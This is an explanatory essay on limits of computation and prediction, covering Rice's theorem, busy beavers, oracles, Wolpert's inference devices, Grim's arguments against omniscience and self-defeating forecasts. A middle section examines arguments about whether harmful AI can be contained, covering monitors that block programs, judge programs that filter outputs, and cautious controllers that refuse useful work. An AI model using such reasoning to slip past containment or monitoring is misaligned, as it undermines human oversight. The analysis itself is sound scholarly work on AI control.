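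Henry Rice used this idea in 1953 to prove a more general result, known as Rice's theorem. It covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends only on what a program computes and not on how its code is written. The theorem says that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. To see why, suppose that some program G has the property and that a program that loops forever on every input does not. (If the looping program has it, the same argument works for the opposite property.) To find out whether a program T stops on input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I, discards the result, and then does whatever G does. If T stops, the new program computes exactly what G computes, so it has the property. If T never stops, the new program never stops either, so it lacks the property. A program that could test for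 the property could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The restriction to what a program computes matters because some other properties are easy to check, such as whether a program's text is longer than a thousand characters or whether the program stops within a thousand steps on a given input. But no general method can tell whether two programs always give the same results, or whether a password checker accepts exactly one password.

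Some undecidable questions are not about programs. Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900, was to find a method for telling whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. As Zhang explains, for every program there is an equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts, so the method Hilbert wanted would solve the halting problem.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, before Turing's work, can be derived from the halting problem, at least for axioms that prove only true statements. Suppose a program can list the axioms, and for every program p they prove either "p stops" or "p never stops". Then one could decide halting by going through all the proofs until one of these two statements turned up. No program can decide halting, so there must be some program for which the axioms prove neither statement. That program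 never stops, because if it did, a record of its steps would be a proof that it stops. J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 version of the theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent and can express basic arithmetic. An agent that reasons from a fixed set of such axioms cannot get round this by searching faster, since the proof it is looking for does not exist. It could adopt stronger axioms, which may settle that statement but will leave others open.

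The length of the shortest description of a string is also uncomputable. This length, called the string's Kolmogorov complexity, is that of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million random digits almost certainly do not. If a program of 10,000 characters could compute the complexity of any string, a few more lines would make it go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is over a million. Such a string must exist, because only finitely many programs have up to a million characters. But the new program prints that string and is only slightly longer than 10,000 characters, which contradicts the string's complexity being over a million.

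An agent can therefore find a short description and show that it works, but it cannot, in general, tell that a description is the shortest. Zhang's intuitive explanation is that some shorter program might still be running and might eventually print the string. Gregory Chaitin proved a related limit on axioms. For any suitable axioms, there is a number L such that no particular string can be proved from them to have complexity above L, even though all but finitely many strings do.

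### Busy beavers

The halting problem can also be turned into a sequence of numbers. Take all the Turing machines with n states that use only the symbols 0 and 1, and start each of them on a tape of 0s. Some run for ever. Among those that stop, BB(n) is the number of steps taken by the one that runs longest. (Tibor Radó, who introduced these "busy beavers" in 1962, also counted the 1s they leave on the tape.)

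*At the Limits of Computability* (2026), which describes AI systems searching for new results in this area, explains why these numbers are so informative. If a machine with n states is still running after BB(n) steps, it will never stop. Anyone who knew BB(n) could therefore determine whether each n-state machine halts by running it for that many steps, and any larger number would also work. Because no program can solve the halting problem, no program can compute BB(n), or even an upper bound on it, for every n. The sequence eventually outgrows every computable sequence.

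A Busy Beaver value is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with a given number of states takes when started on a blank tape. The values for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. There are about 17 trillion five-state machines, and in 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870 steps. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) presents the proof that no other five-state machine halts later, and the proof checker Rocq has verified that result. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), volunteers also completed a Lean version of the proof in July 2026. One of them, Marcelo Fornet, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate everything except the arguments about two difficult machines, which followed within two weeks.

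The exact value of BB(6) is unknown, but BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound using three towers of powers, each of the form 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 and so on. The first tower has eight tens, the second has as many tens as the first tower's value, and the third has as many tens as the second tower's value. BB(6) is larger than the third tower's value. Finding BB(6) exactly would require deciding whether a machine called Antihydra ever stops, which depends on what happens to a number when a simple arithmetical rule is applied to it repeatedly.

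The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZF, are strong enough for almost all of ordinary mathematics, but they do not settle the value of BB(n) for large enough n. Consider a machine that goes through every possible proof from these axioms and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove its own consistency. ZF also cannot prove the value of BB(n) when n is the size of this machine. If it could, running the machine for BB(n) steps and seeing that it had not stopped would complete a proof in ZF that the machine never stops, and therefore that ZF is consistent.

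Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, noted that nobody knew whether the smallest such machine had closer to 10 states or a million. Their machine had 7,910. The record fell to 748 within weeks and to 432 by August 2025. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, it fell again from 335 to 215 between 11 and 21 October 2026, with ChatGPT or Claude contributing to each of the last three improvements. Assuming that ZF is sound, the smallest n for which it fails to settle BB(n) is therefore between 6 and 215. Aaronson's informed guess, in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, is that it might be as low as 7, 8 or 9.

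Most mathematicians are nevertheless confident that ZF is consistent, and so that the 215-state machine never stops. Stronger axioms would prove both, but they would still leave open whether some other machines stop. The wiki lists a 493-state machine for which a much stronger system can't settle the question.

### What does not follow

Turing's theorem allows particular cases of the halting problem to be solved. For example, mathematicians have determined whether each five-state Turing machine halts, although some machines took years and needed their own proofs.

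The theorem also applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A computer with 300 bits of memory and no outside input can be in only 2^300 states, or about 2 × 10^90. Each state determines the next, so a computer that returns to an earlier state will loop forever. If it has not stopped after 2^300 steps, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. Whether it halts is therefore decidable, and the test needs little memory. It can be done by running two copies, one at twice the speed of the other, until either the fast copy stops or the two are in the same state again. But the test could take far too long, since a computer that took 10^18 steps a second would have completed only about 4 × 10^35 steps since the Big Bang.

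Whether a program halts on a real computer can be decided in principle, because the computer's memory is finite. Melo and colleagues argue that the halting problem still matters for real machines, because checking one computer takes a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it. They are right that the series never ends, but with the two-copy method each checker needs only slightly more than twice the memory of the computer it checks. The practical obstacle is the running time, which becomes impractically long.

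In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives a better answer to the point that real computers have finite memory. A designer may want a guarantee that covers a program on every finite computer, however large. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can certify this in general, because of a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot about statements that are true in some finite structure. For example, a program that halts has used only a finite amount of memory, so asking whether it would halt on some finite computer is the halting problem again. This limits guarantees for all hardware, but a buyer with one computer of known size can ask for a guarantee that covers only that computer.

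Undecidability also does not make any particular puzzle hard. Zhang would like to use the fundamental limits of computation to build codes that no AI could break, but concedes that the lack of a general solver does not make the particular instances used in a code secure. An attacker could always solve an instance with a 300-bit key by trying every key, so its security still depends on how much computation an attack would take.

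### Can a program detect harm?

The best-known application of these results to AI is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagine a program Harm(R, D) that decides whether running program R on data D will harm human beings. A second program, Control, would block R if the answer is yes and allow it if the answer is no. To show that Harm cannot exist, they construct this:

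```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

Here T is any Turing machine, run in isolation, and HarmHumans() is an explicit procedure that hurts people. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops on I. If Harm worked on every program, it would work on HaltHarm and so solve the halting problem. They conclude that containing a superintelligence is incomputable.

The theorem is correct. It is essentially Rice's argument with harm as the property. The step from there to superintelligence is much weaker.

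A laboratory that builds an AI wants to know about that system, not about every possible program. This alone does not defeat the argument from the halting problem, because one system can receive infinitely many inputs, and a question about all of them can be undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on this. They assume that a superintelligence could simulate any Turing machine T on any input and that its language contains the instruction HarmHumans(). But a system that can simulate T and can hurt people will not necessarily hurt people when T halts. They quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Suppose someone tells a conscientious clerk to work through T by hand and to attack a colleague if it ever halts. The clerk can simulate T but will refuse to attack anyone, whatever T is, and we can know this without solving the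 halting problem. Proving that an AI would also refuse may be extremely difficult, but HaltHarm is no evidence that it is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment as exact, so control must stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A more cautious controller could allow a program only if it finds a proof of harmlessness within a day. This controller is computable, and if its definition of harm is right, its only mistakes are blocking harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues say that the best case is a small but positive rate of error, and they infer that one AI cannot guarantee zero catastrophic risk from another. The inference fails if all the errors can be of this harmless kind. They do raise the worry that a very secure system might be useless, and the question that matters seems to be how many useful programs a cautious controller would block. The theorem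 implies that it would block some harmless programs, but doesn't establish whether any of them would be useful.

The harmful step in HaltHarm is also labelled, so a monitor could let T run and cut the power when the program reached HarmHumans(), without predicting whether it would. Real harm has no such label, and an email that starts a war may look like any other email. The difficulty of recognising that email has little to do with the halting problem.

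Alfonseca and colleagues also compare containment with the busy beaver problem. When they wrote, nobody had determined whether about 40 five-state machines ever halt, and they thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence, with vastly more states, would be harder to inspect. But a program's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to inspect. Those five-state machines were the ones left after researchers had dealt with trillions of easier ones. A program of a million lines can be easier to understand than one of them if its programmers wrote it to be understood.

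### Choosing programs that can be checked

Melo and colleagues accept the undecidability theorem, under which no method can check an arbitrary AI. They argue that designers should therefore stop building arbitrary AIs and instead start from components with a proven property, combining them only in ways that preserve it. Designers can build infinitely many systems this way, each with a proof that it has the property.

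Their main example is a neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does a finite amount of arithmetic, so the network always stops. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, and in principle one could check the output for each. It takes less computation to add a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output. When the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless stock answer instead. The system therefore returns only outputs that the judge accepts, whatever the network does.

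An AI agent usually runs such a network in a loop, which might never end. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a built-in counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest steadily reducing the system's reward for continuing to run. This is a weaker safeguard than the counter because the system may still fail to stop.

A system that is sure to halt can still have undecidable properties, so the claim that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable is too strong. For any program T, we can write a new program that takes a number n, runs T for n steps, and prints "bad" if T has stopped and "good" otherwise. The new program always halts, but it prints "bad" for some n exactly when T eventually stops. A general method for telling whether such programs ever print "bad" would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.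 The claim does hold if the inputs also have a maximum size, as they do in the neural network example.

The judge is the other weak point, as Melo and colleagues partly acknowledge. They assume that somebody has already turned human values into a program that can assess an output, and they say that defining this program would be the main practical difficulty. If the output is itself software, a judge that had to decide exactly which software is harmful would be subject to the theorem it was meant to avoid. It could reject whatever it cannot verify, which would keep the system safe but might make it refuse a good deal of useful work. Melo and colleagues also say that a system whose alignment is decidable may turn out, when checked, not to be aligned.

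In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves as specified, was available in practice only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They thought it could not be applied to programs that are written in general-purpose languages and have the whole world as their environment.

In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. Anthropic describes the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software by feeding it unusual inputs. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million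 Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026). Proof-checking software can confirm them line by line, so nobody has to trust Claude's judgement.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally, with no crash or memory error, on inputs of under 64 megabytes. An input of that size can have about half a billion bits, so trying every input would be hopeless, and the proofs must work by reasoning about the code. Rice's theorem (1953) does not rule out such proofs, because they are about particular programs. Where Claude found a bug, the engineers could also change the program until the proof went through.

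The guarantees depend on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, so they could fail if the real machine behaves differently. "Does not crash" is also a far simpler property than "does not harm anyone", which nobody knows how to write down exactly. People wrote these libraries line by line, but a large neural network gets its behaviour from training and is not designed to be easy to check. A developer who followed the advice of Melo and colleagues might have to give up some very capable systems because no one could prove enough about them.

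## Whether an infinite computer or an omniscient mind escapes

Turing's proof uses the supposed halting checker to build a program that does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so it applies only to checkers that are themselves programs. It leaves open whether something other than a program could tell whether any given program halts. In 1939 Turing described machines that could consult such a thing, which he called an oracle, but he did not try to explain how it worked.

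### Oracles and their own halting problems

A program with a halting oracle could solve many problems that no ordinary program can. To find BB(6), it would ask the oracle which six-state machines halt, run those machines, and report the length of the longest run. It could find the shortest description of a string in a similar way.

But programs that consult this oracle have their own halting problem. Suppose a program H, which may also consult the oracle, could tell whether any such program stops. A new Contrary built from H could consult the oracle too, so H would have to be right about it, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

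This doesn't refute the oracle, which only has to be right about ordinary programs. The new Contrary is not an ordinary program.

The halting oracle can't answer some natural questions, such as whether a program stops on every possible input. The oracle can settle any one input, so we could write a second program that uses it to check each input in order and stops at the first one on which the original program would run forever. Whether this search stops is a halting question about a program that uses the oracle, and no program with only the halting oracle can answer all questions of this kind.

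A second, stronger oracle could answer them, but the programs that consult it would have their own halting problem. Hamkins, in *Infinite time Turing machines*, writes the resulting series as 0, 0′, 0″ and so on, where each level is strictly harder than the one before. *Halin's Infinite Ray Theorems* (2023), which uses these levels to measure how hard some theorems about infinite graphs are, describes how mathematicians continue the series past all the finite levels. According to *Hypercomputation*, every function from whole numbers to whole numbers can be computed by a program with a suitable oracle, but no single oracle is enough for all of them.

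### Infinitely many steps in two minutes

A machine that could complete an infinite search could settle Goldbach's conjecture even if no counterexample exists. In *Accelerating Turing Machines*, Copeland discusses a Turing machine that takes a minute over its first step, half a minute over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in two minutes. To find out whether a program stops, the machine could write 0 on a reserved square, run the program, and change the 0 to a 1 if the program ever stops. After two minutes, the square would show the right answer.

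Several philosophers have thought that this idea contradicts itself. In 1954 James Thomson described a lamp whose button someone presses after one minute, again after another half-minute, and so on, halving the wait each time. Thomson argued that the lamp could not be on at the end of two minutes, because each time it was turned on, it was then turned off, and that it could not be off for a similar reason. Paul Benacerraf answered that the instructions cover only the time before the two minutes are up, so the lamp could be either on or off at the end without contradicting them. Thomson later called his argument "worthless". Bertrand Russell had already said that running through all the digits of π was "medically impossible" rather than logically impossible.

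The lamp does show that the description of such a machine has to include a rule for what happens after infinitely many steps. The halting test needs only a very weak rule, because its reserved square changes at most once. Hamkins describes a model with a complete rule. After infinitely many steps, the machine enters a special "limit" state, and each square of the tape shows the value it had settled on, or 1 if it never settled. Under this rule, Thomson's lamp would be on. The machine then continues and can complete more infinite searches.

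These machines solve the ordinary halting problem by running the program and answering "no" if they reach the limit state before it stops. They can also decide whether any statement of elementary number theory is true, including the statement that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. But the diagonal argument also applies to them, so none of them can tell in general which machines of their own kind will stop. Hamkins and Andy Lewis proved that one of these machines can recognise a certain infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that none of them can write out from a blank start, a weakness that ordinary programs lack. They named the result the "Lost Melody Theorem", after a tune that someone can recognise but cannot sing.

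Physicists have suggested how relativity might produce the same effect. A mathematician leaves graduate students on Earth to search for a counterexample, boards a rocket, and accelerates so that a finite time on board corresponds to an infinite time on Earth. If the students or their successors find a counterexample, they send a radio signal. The plan requires the Earth and the search to last for ever, which is a physical objection rather than a logical one.

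### Laplace's demon as an inference device

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence, now usually called Laplace's demon, that knows all the forces of nature and the position of every body at one moment. "Nothing would be uncertain" for it, in the translation Svozil quotes in *Physical Unknowables*. Svozil presents the common objection that a deterministic world can contain a general-purpose computer, and no program can forecast everything such a computer will do. This objection does not apply to a demon with a halting oracle.

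It could not ignore two theorems by the physicist David Wolpert. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, starts from the set U of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X gives the device's configuration in each history, including the question it is considering. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, yes or no, and each answer occurs in at least one history. Now take any variable Γ that has at least two possible values, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ, there is a setup x such that

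in every history u with X(u) = x, Y(u) is "yes" exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

In other words, for each question of the form "Is Γ equal to γ?", some way of setting up the device guarantees a correct answer. Wolpert's smallest example has only three possible histories. Here Γ is the sky:

| History | Setup | Conclusion | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | cloudy |
| b | 2 | no | cloudy |
| c | 1 | no | clear |

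Setup 1 is for asking whether the sky is cloudy. It leaves histories a and c, and the device answers correctly in both. Setup 2 is for asking whether the sky is clear. It leaves only history b, in which the device correctly answers "no". Because the device answers both questions correctly, it infers the state of the sky.

The second answer is suspicious because the device always answers "no" with setup 2, and it is right only because setup 2 never occurs under a clear sky. Wolpert accepts this and remarks that a device can meet the definition even by being right by accident. This leniency strengthens his negative results, since a device that fails this test would also fail a stricter one.

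The first demon theorem is that every device fails to infer something. Let Γ be whether the device's conclusion is "no". To infer Γ, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your conclusion 'no'?" Answering "yes" makes its conclusion "yes", and answering "no" makes its conclusion "no", so either answer is wrong. Every setup occurs in at least one history, so no setup can guarantee a correct answer. The device in the table gets this question wrong in all three histories.

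The question that defeats a device need not mention the device. Suppose Laplace's demon must answer by 11 o'clock in a universe whose laws never let two different states turn into the same one. Each possible state of the universe at 11 in which the demon's answer is "yes" will have become a particular state by noon, and these noon states form a set. If the demon is asked beforehand whether the universe will be outside that set at noon, its answer is certain to be wrong. Adding a second demon for the questions that defeat the first, and an overseer to choose between them, doesn't help, because the whole team counts as one device and the theorem supplies a question that defeats it.

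### Two devices that predict each other

Wolpert's second demon theorem shows that two devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions if they are independently configurable, meaning that any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. If the first device can infer the second, it has a setup that guarantees its answer matches the second's (Y₁ = Y₂). If the second can infer the first, it has a setup that guarantees its answer is the opposite of the first's (Y₂ ≠ Y₁). Because the devices are independently configurable, both setups can occur together, and the two answers would then have to be both the same and different.

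*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) illustrates this with a rectangular grid. Each place on the grid holds a purple particle and a yellow particle, each pointing up or down. Choosing a row sets up the purple device, and choosing a column sets up the yellow one. Each device's conclusion is the direction of its own particle where the row and column meet. The purple device can infer the yellow one if the two particles match everywhere in some row and differ everywhere in another. But every column crosses both of those rows, so no column can be all matches or all differences. The yellow device therefore cannot infer the purple one, however large the grid is.

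The theorem allows at most one device to infer all the others. Each of the others then has at least three different yes-or-no variables that it cannot infer, provided that their conclusions are not just relabelled versions of each other. This parallels the example of the two omnipotent agents and the feather, because two independent predictors cannot both be guaranteed to foresee each other's answers.

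### What the demon theorems rule out

Wolpert's proofs do not depend on how a device works, or on chaos or quantum mechanics. They hold in a universe with finitely many possible histories, where the halping problem does not arise, and for devices more powerful than any program. Wolpert pointed out in an earlier paper, *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, that similar limits would apply to an infinitely fast computer, and even to one that received the correct prediction as part of its input.

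Still, the first theorem guarantees only one contrived failure per device, so a demon could be right about every eclipse and every election. Wolpert wrote that Laplace was wrong only "in a limited sense", and that in practice the limits are often irrelevant because people want to know about particular things. He also proved that for any variable, some device infers it. Oracles follow the same pattern, but this result is fairly weak because the lenient definition counts almost any pair of functions as a device, and a device can pass by answering "no" in histories where "no" happens to be right.

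It is also doubtful that the theorem is mainly about prediction. The definition does not mention time, so the result still holds if the device gives its answer after the event, with complete records in front of it. What defeats the device is having to answer "yes" or "no" when the answer itself decides what would have been correct. Suppose somebody asks Alice, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" She may know perfectly well that she is about to say "no". She just can't use that "no" to report it truthfully. Wolpert could reply that the conclusion is meant to be what Alice thinks, not what she says. But people can think more than one thing at a time, and they can also decline to answer. So when Wolpert wrote that human intelligence is "guaranteed" to be wrong sometimes, he was right only about people who have to answer every question with a yes or a no. (Human intelligence is wrong sometimes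 anyway.)

The theorems also assume that the device is part of the universe it describes. If the demon watches from outside and its thoughts make no difference to any history in U, the theorems do not apply to it. One could enlarge U to include the demon's thoughts, and many theologians would insist on this, since they think God's knowledge is among the things God knows. The question is then whether any mind could know everything, including itself.

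### Sentences about what an omniscient being knows

The philosopher Patrick Grim has argued for decades that no mind could. Grim, in *Problems with Omniscience*, defines an omniscient being as one that knows all truths and believes no falsehoods, and begins with a sentence much like Alice's question:

(1) X does not believe that (1) is true.

Any name can replace X. If (1) is true, there is a truth that X does not believe. If (1) is false, X believes it and so believes a falsehood. Either way, X is not omniscient.

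If X is Bob, who has never heard of sentence (1), then (1) looks like a true report about what Bob believes. This makes it harder to treat (1) like the ancient liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which many philosophers think makes no genuine claim. A defender of omniscience who treated (1) that way would have to hold that the same words make a claim about Bob but not about God.

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a more careful version in 1960, which philosophers call the paradox of the Knower. In Grim's application to omniscience, it uses three principles:

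- If the being knows something, it is true.
- The being knows that this is so, for each particular statement.
- If the being knows something, it also knows whatever follows from it.

Arithmetic is enough to construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "The being does not know S", by using numbers as codes for sentences. The contradiction then takes three steps:

1. Suppose the being knows S. Then S is true, so the being does not know S. This is a contradiction, so the being does not know S.
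2. That is just what S states, so S is true.
3. We have now derived S from a single assumption, that if the being knows S then S is true. The being knows this assumption, by the second principle, and knows whatever follows from it, by the third. So the being knows S, which contradicts step 1.

None of the three principles requires the being to know every truth, so the paradox also threatens minds that know much less. But ordinary people can easily escape it, because they fail to draw most of the consequences of what they know and may not be sure that everything they take themselves to know is true. An omniscient being would have no such uncertainty about its own reliability.

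The usual technical remedy is a hierarchy, as in the work of Bertrand Russell and Alfred Tarski. Words such as "true" and "known" come in levels, and each applies only to sentences on lower levels. No sentence can then describe its own truth, so S is not well formed. Grim replies that this gives up omniscience, because "knows the truths on all levels" no longer has a meaning. That loss is real, but anyone who adopts the hierarchy also loses the use of "all truths" in logic and mathematics, so it would be odd to treat it as a special defect of God.

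### Whether there are too many truths to know

Grim's best-known argument uses Cantor's theorem that a set always has more subsets than members, and it does not need self-referential sentences. A set of three things, for example, has eight subsets, counting the empty one and the whole set. Suppose there were a set T of all truths, and pick one truth t from it. For each subset of T, there is a separate truth about whether t belongs to it. So there are at least as many truths as subsets of T, and therefore more truths than members of T. This means T leaves out some truth, which contradicts the assumption that it contains them all. Grim concludes that there is no set of all truths for an omniscient being to know.

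Alvin Plantinga accepted that there is no set of all truths but asked why that should matter. In their published correspondence, *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (1993), Plantinga and Grim debate whether a claim about every truth requires such a set. Plantinga thought it obvious that every proposition is either true or not true, and this does not seem to require a set of all propositions. A being could likewise know every true proposition without there being a set of the things it knows.

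This seems right as a reply to the argument about sets. Mathematicians say that every set has a set of all its subsets, and they mean all sets, even though there is no set of all sets. Also, the argument supplies a truth outside any given set of truths, but a defender can say that God knows that truth too.

Grim therefore restated the argument without sets. Take any property that supposedly belongs to all truths and to nothing else, and call the things that have it t's. Suppose some rule g pairs each t with a property that either some t's have or nothing has. Consider the property D of being a t that lacks the property g pairs it with. If g pairs some t* with D, then t* has D exactly when it does not, which is impossible. Any such rule therefore leaves out a property, so there are more of these properties than t's. There is a different truth about each of these properties, so there are also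 more truths than t's, and some truths lack the original property.

Plantinga replied that D does not exist. He conceded that this has a drawback, but he found the existence of D far less obvious than the claim that every proposition is true or not true, and he held that if one of the two had to be rejected, it should be the less obvious one. Grim objected that Plantinga had no general rule for which diagonal properties to reject. He added that even if D is not a property, it is still some sort of condition or specification, and he could repeat the argument using conditions or specifications instead.

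Plantinga also thought that Grim's position undermines itself. Grim concludes that no proposition is about all propositions, but this conclusion appears to be a proposition about all propositions. Grim had suggested putting scare quotes around the offending phrases, but Plantinga asked what the conclusion would be without the quotation marks. It is hard to see a good answer. Lembke (2012) considers Plantinga's case decisive. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, answers Grim differently by denying that "truth" picks out a proper kind of thing. If that is right, we can infer little about omniscience from the lack of a set of truths.

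The restated argument is harder to dismiss than the one about sets, and the matter is not settled. Plantinga and Grim agreed that the difficulty is not limited to theology. If Grim is right, nobody can say that everything is identical to itself. The argument is about whether "everything" makes sense, so more intelligence would not resolve the difficulty.

### Knowing that I am the one making a mess

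Another objection to omniscience concerns what people know about themselves. Grim borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry. A shopper follows a trail of spilled sugar around a supermarket aisle, looking for the person responsible, and then realises that the sugar is coming from a torn sack in his own cart. He now knows "I am making a mess". If the shopper is Grim, this is different from knowing that Patrick Grim is making a mess, because he could know that but have forgotten that he is Patrick Grim. It is also different from knowing that the man in the shop's mirror is making a mess. Only the thought about himself explains why he stops to tidy up. Nobody else can know what Grim knows when he thinks it, and Grim is not omniscient, so no one is omniscient.

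Perry's view was that the shopper enters a new belief state without coming to believe a new proposition. If so, God can know the same fact in another way. Grim replies that the shopper has plainly learned something. Yujin Nagasawa suggested instead that a being is omniscient if it knows everything that a being of its kind could know. Grim points out that a stone would then be omniscient, because it could not know anything. The same sort of objection defeated the definition of omnipotence under which McEar is omnipotent because he can scratch his ear.

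Even if Grim is right and Perry is wrong, it is unclear how much an omniscient being would be missing. It could know that Grim is spilling the sugar, that he has not noticed, and what he will think when he looks down. It lacks only the ability to think truly, of itself, "I am the one spilling it". Like the ability to say truthfully that one is the only son of Charles and Ida, this depends on who one is, and being the person who made the mess does not make an agent better informed about the supermarket.

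### Knowing every halting fact

None of these arguments rules out a mind that is not a program and knows, for every program and input, whether the program stops. Each program either stops on a given input or runs forever, so there is a definite infinite table that lists every pair of program and input with the correct answer. No program can produce this table, but the table is not contradictory, and neither is a mind whose beliefs match it.

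Grim's argument from Cantor's theorem does not apply to the halting facts, because they form a countable set. The Knower paradox does not apply either, because statements about whether ordinary programs halt do not use the word "known". These statements also do not use the word "I", so they avoid the argument about first-person knowledge.

Turing's proof does restrict what such a mind could pass on. The mind could answer any question about an ordinary program, but it could not write a finite handbook that let a clerk work out all the answers, because a clerk following the handbook would be carrying out a program. No one could use the mind to build an ordinary Contrary either, because a program has to consult the mind to do the opposite of what the mind believes, and a program that consults the mind is not ordinary.

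Suppose someone does connect the mind to a computer and runs a program that queries the mind about whether the program will stop, then does the opposite of what the mind answers. The mind may know that it will answer "stops" and that the program will then run for ever. But it can't give the program a correct answer.

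## Predicting a system that reacts to the prediction

A program that receives a prediction of its own behavior and then does the opposite is a contrarian system. Much simpler systems can be contrarian too. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If the box is given the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. The box simulates nothing and contains no model of the predictor, yet no intelligence could give it a correct prediction of which light it will flash.

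### Which announcements can come true

Suppose that announcing a prediction p leads to the outcome f(p). The rule f is the system's reaction function, and an announcement is right only if f(p) = p. A prediction that meets this condition is a fixed point, because it comes true once the system has reacted to it. A system with two options can react in only four ways:

| Reaction | Outcome after "red" | Outcome after "green" | Correct announcements |
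|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | red | red | "red" |
| Always green | green | green | "green" |
| Obliging | red | green | both |
| Contrarian | green | red | none |

More intelligence does not help with the contrarian, since there are only two announcements to choose from and both are wrong.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, treat the obliging system as an exception and expect that, in general, no announcement will be right when the outcome depends on it. But when we count the possible reactions, the contrarian looks more like the exception. With two options, it is one of four possible reactions. With n options, (n − 1)ⁿ of the nⁿ possible reactions have no fixed point, meaning no announcement would come true, and these are never more than about 37% of the total. The count doesn't show which reactions are common in practice.

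Forecasts of quantities are often easier to get right. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reports that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, challenged such pessimism with a theorem about market prices, and Herbert Simon published a similar result about election polls the same year. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that a correct public prediction exists if the quantity stays within fixed bounds and the reaction is continuous, meaning roughly that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly.

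For a single quantity, such as a candidate's share of the vote, the proof is short. The share lies between 0 and 1, so f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1. The difference f(p) − p is therefore zero or more at p = 0, and zero or less at p = 1. If f is continuous, the difference must be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that p is a fixed point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both 1954 papers used, extends this to many quantities at once, such as the prices of all the goods in a market.

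Suppose some of a candidate's supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so that a forecast of p gives the candidate a vote share of f(p) = 0.62 − 0.2p. If a pollster announces 56%, the candidate gets 0.62 − 0.112 = 50.8%, and the forecast is wrong. A forecast comes true, even after voters react to it, if p = 0.62 − 0.2p, which gives p = 0.62/1.2, or about 51.7%.

In this example a pollster could also find the answer by trial and error, if the same election could be repeated. Announcing each result as the next forecast gives 56%, 50.8%, 51.8%, 51.6% and so on, approaching 51.7%. This method fails if f(p) = 1 − p, because a forecast of 60% leads to 40%, which leads back to 60%, and the pollster never reaches the fixed point at 50%. These voters reverse the forecast as Ismael's box does, but they still have a fixed point because a vote share can take a middle value, which the box's output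 cannot.

Now suppose the candidate gets 55% if the forecast is 50% or less, and 45% if it is higher. Every forecast up to 50% is too low and every forecast above 50% is too high, so no announced forecast can be right. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, raised this kind of case against Simon. He thought such a jump quite plausible, because crossing 50% changes the predicted winner, which may matter to some voters. A jump does not always rule out a correct forecast. If the candidate's share fell only from 55% to 52% when the forecast passed 50%, an announced forecast of 52% would come true.

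(Votes come in whole numbers, so no real electorate reacts with perfect continuity. But if the result never jumps by more than a few votes at a time, some forecast will be right to within a few votes.)

Even when a correct announcement exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If voters reacted half as strongly, so that f(p) = 0.62 − 0.1p, announcing 51.7% would produce 56.8%, and the right announcement would be 56.4%. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that, in a model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved.

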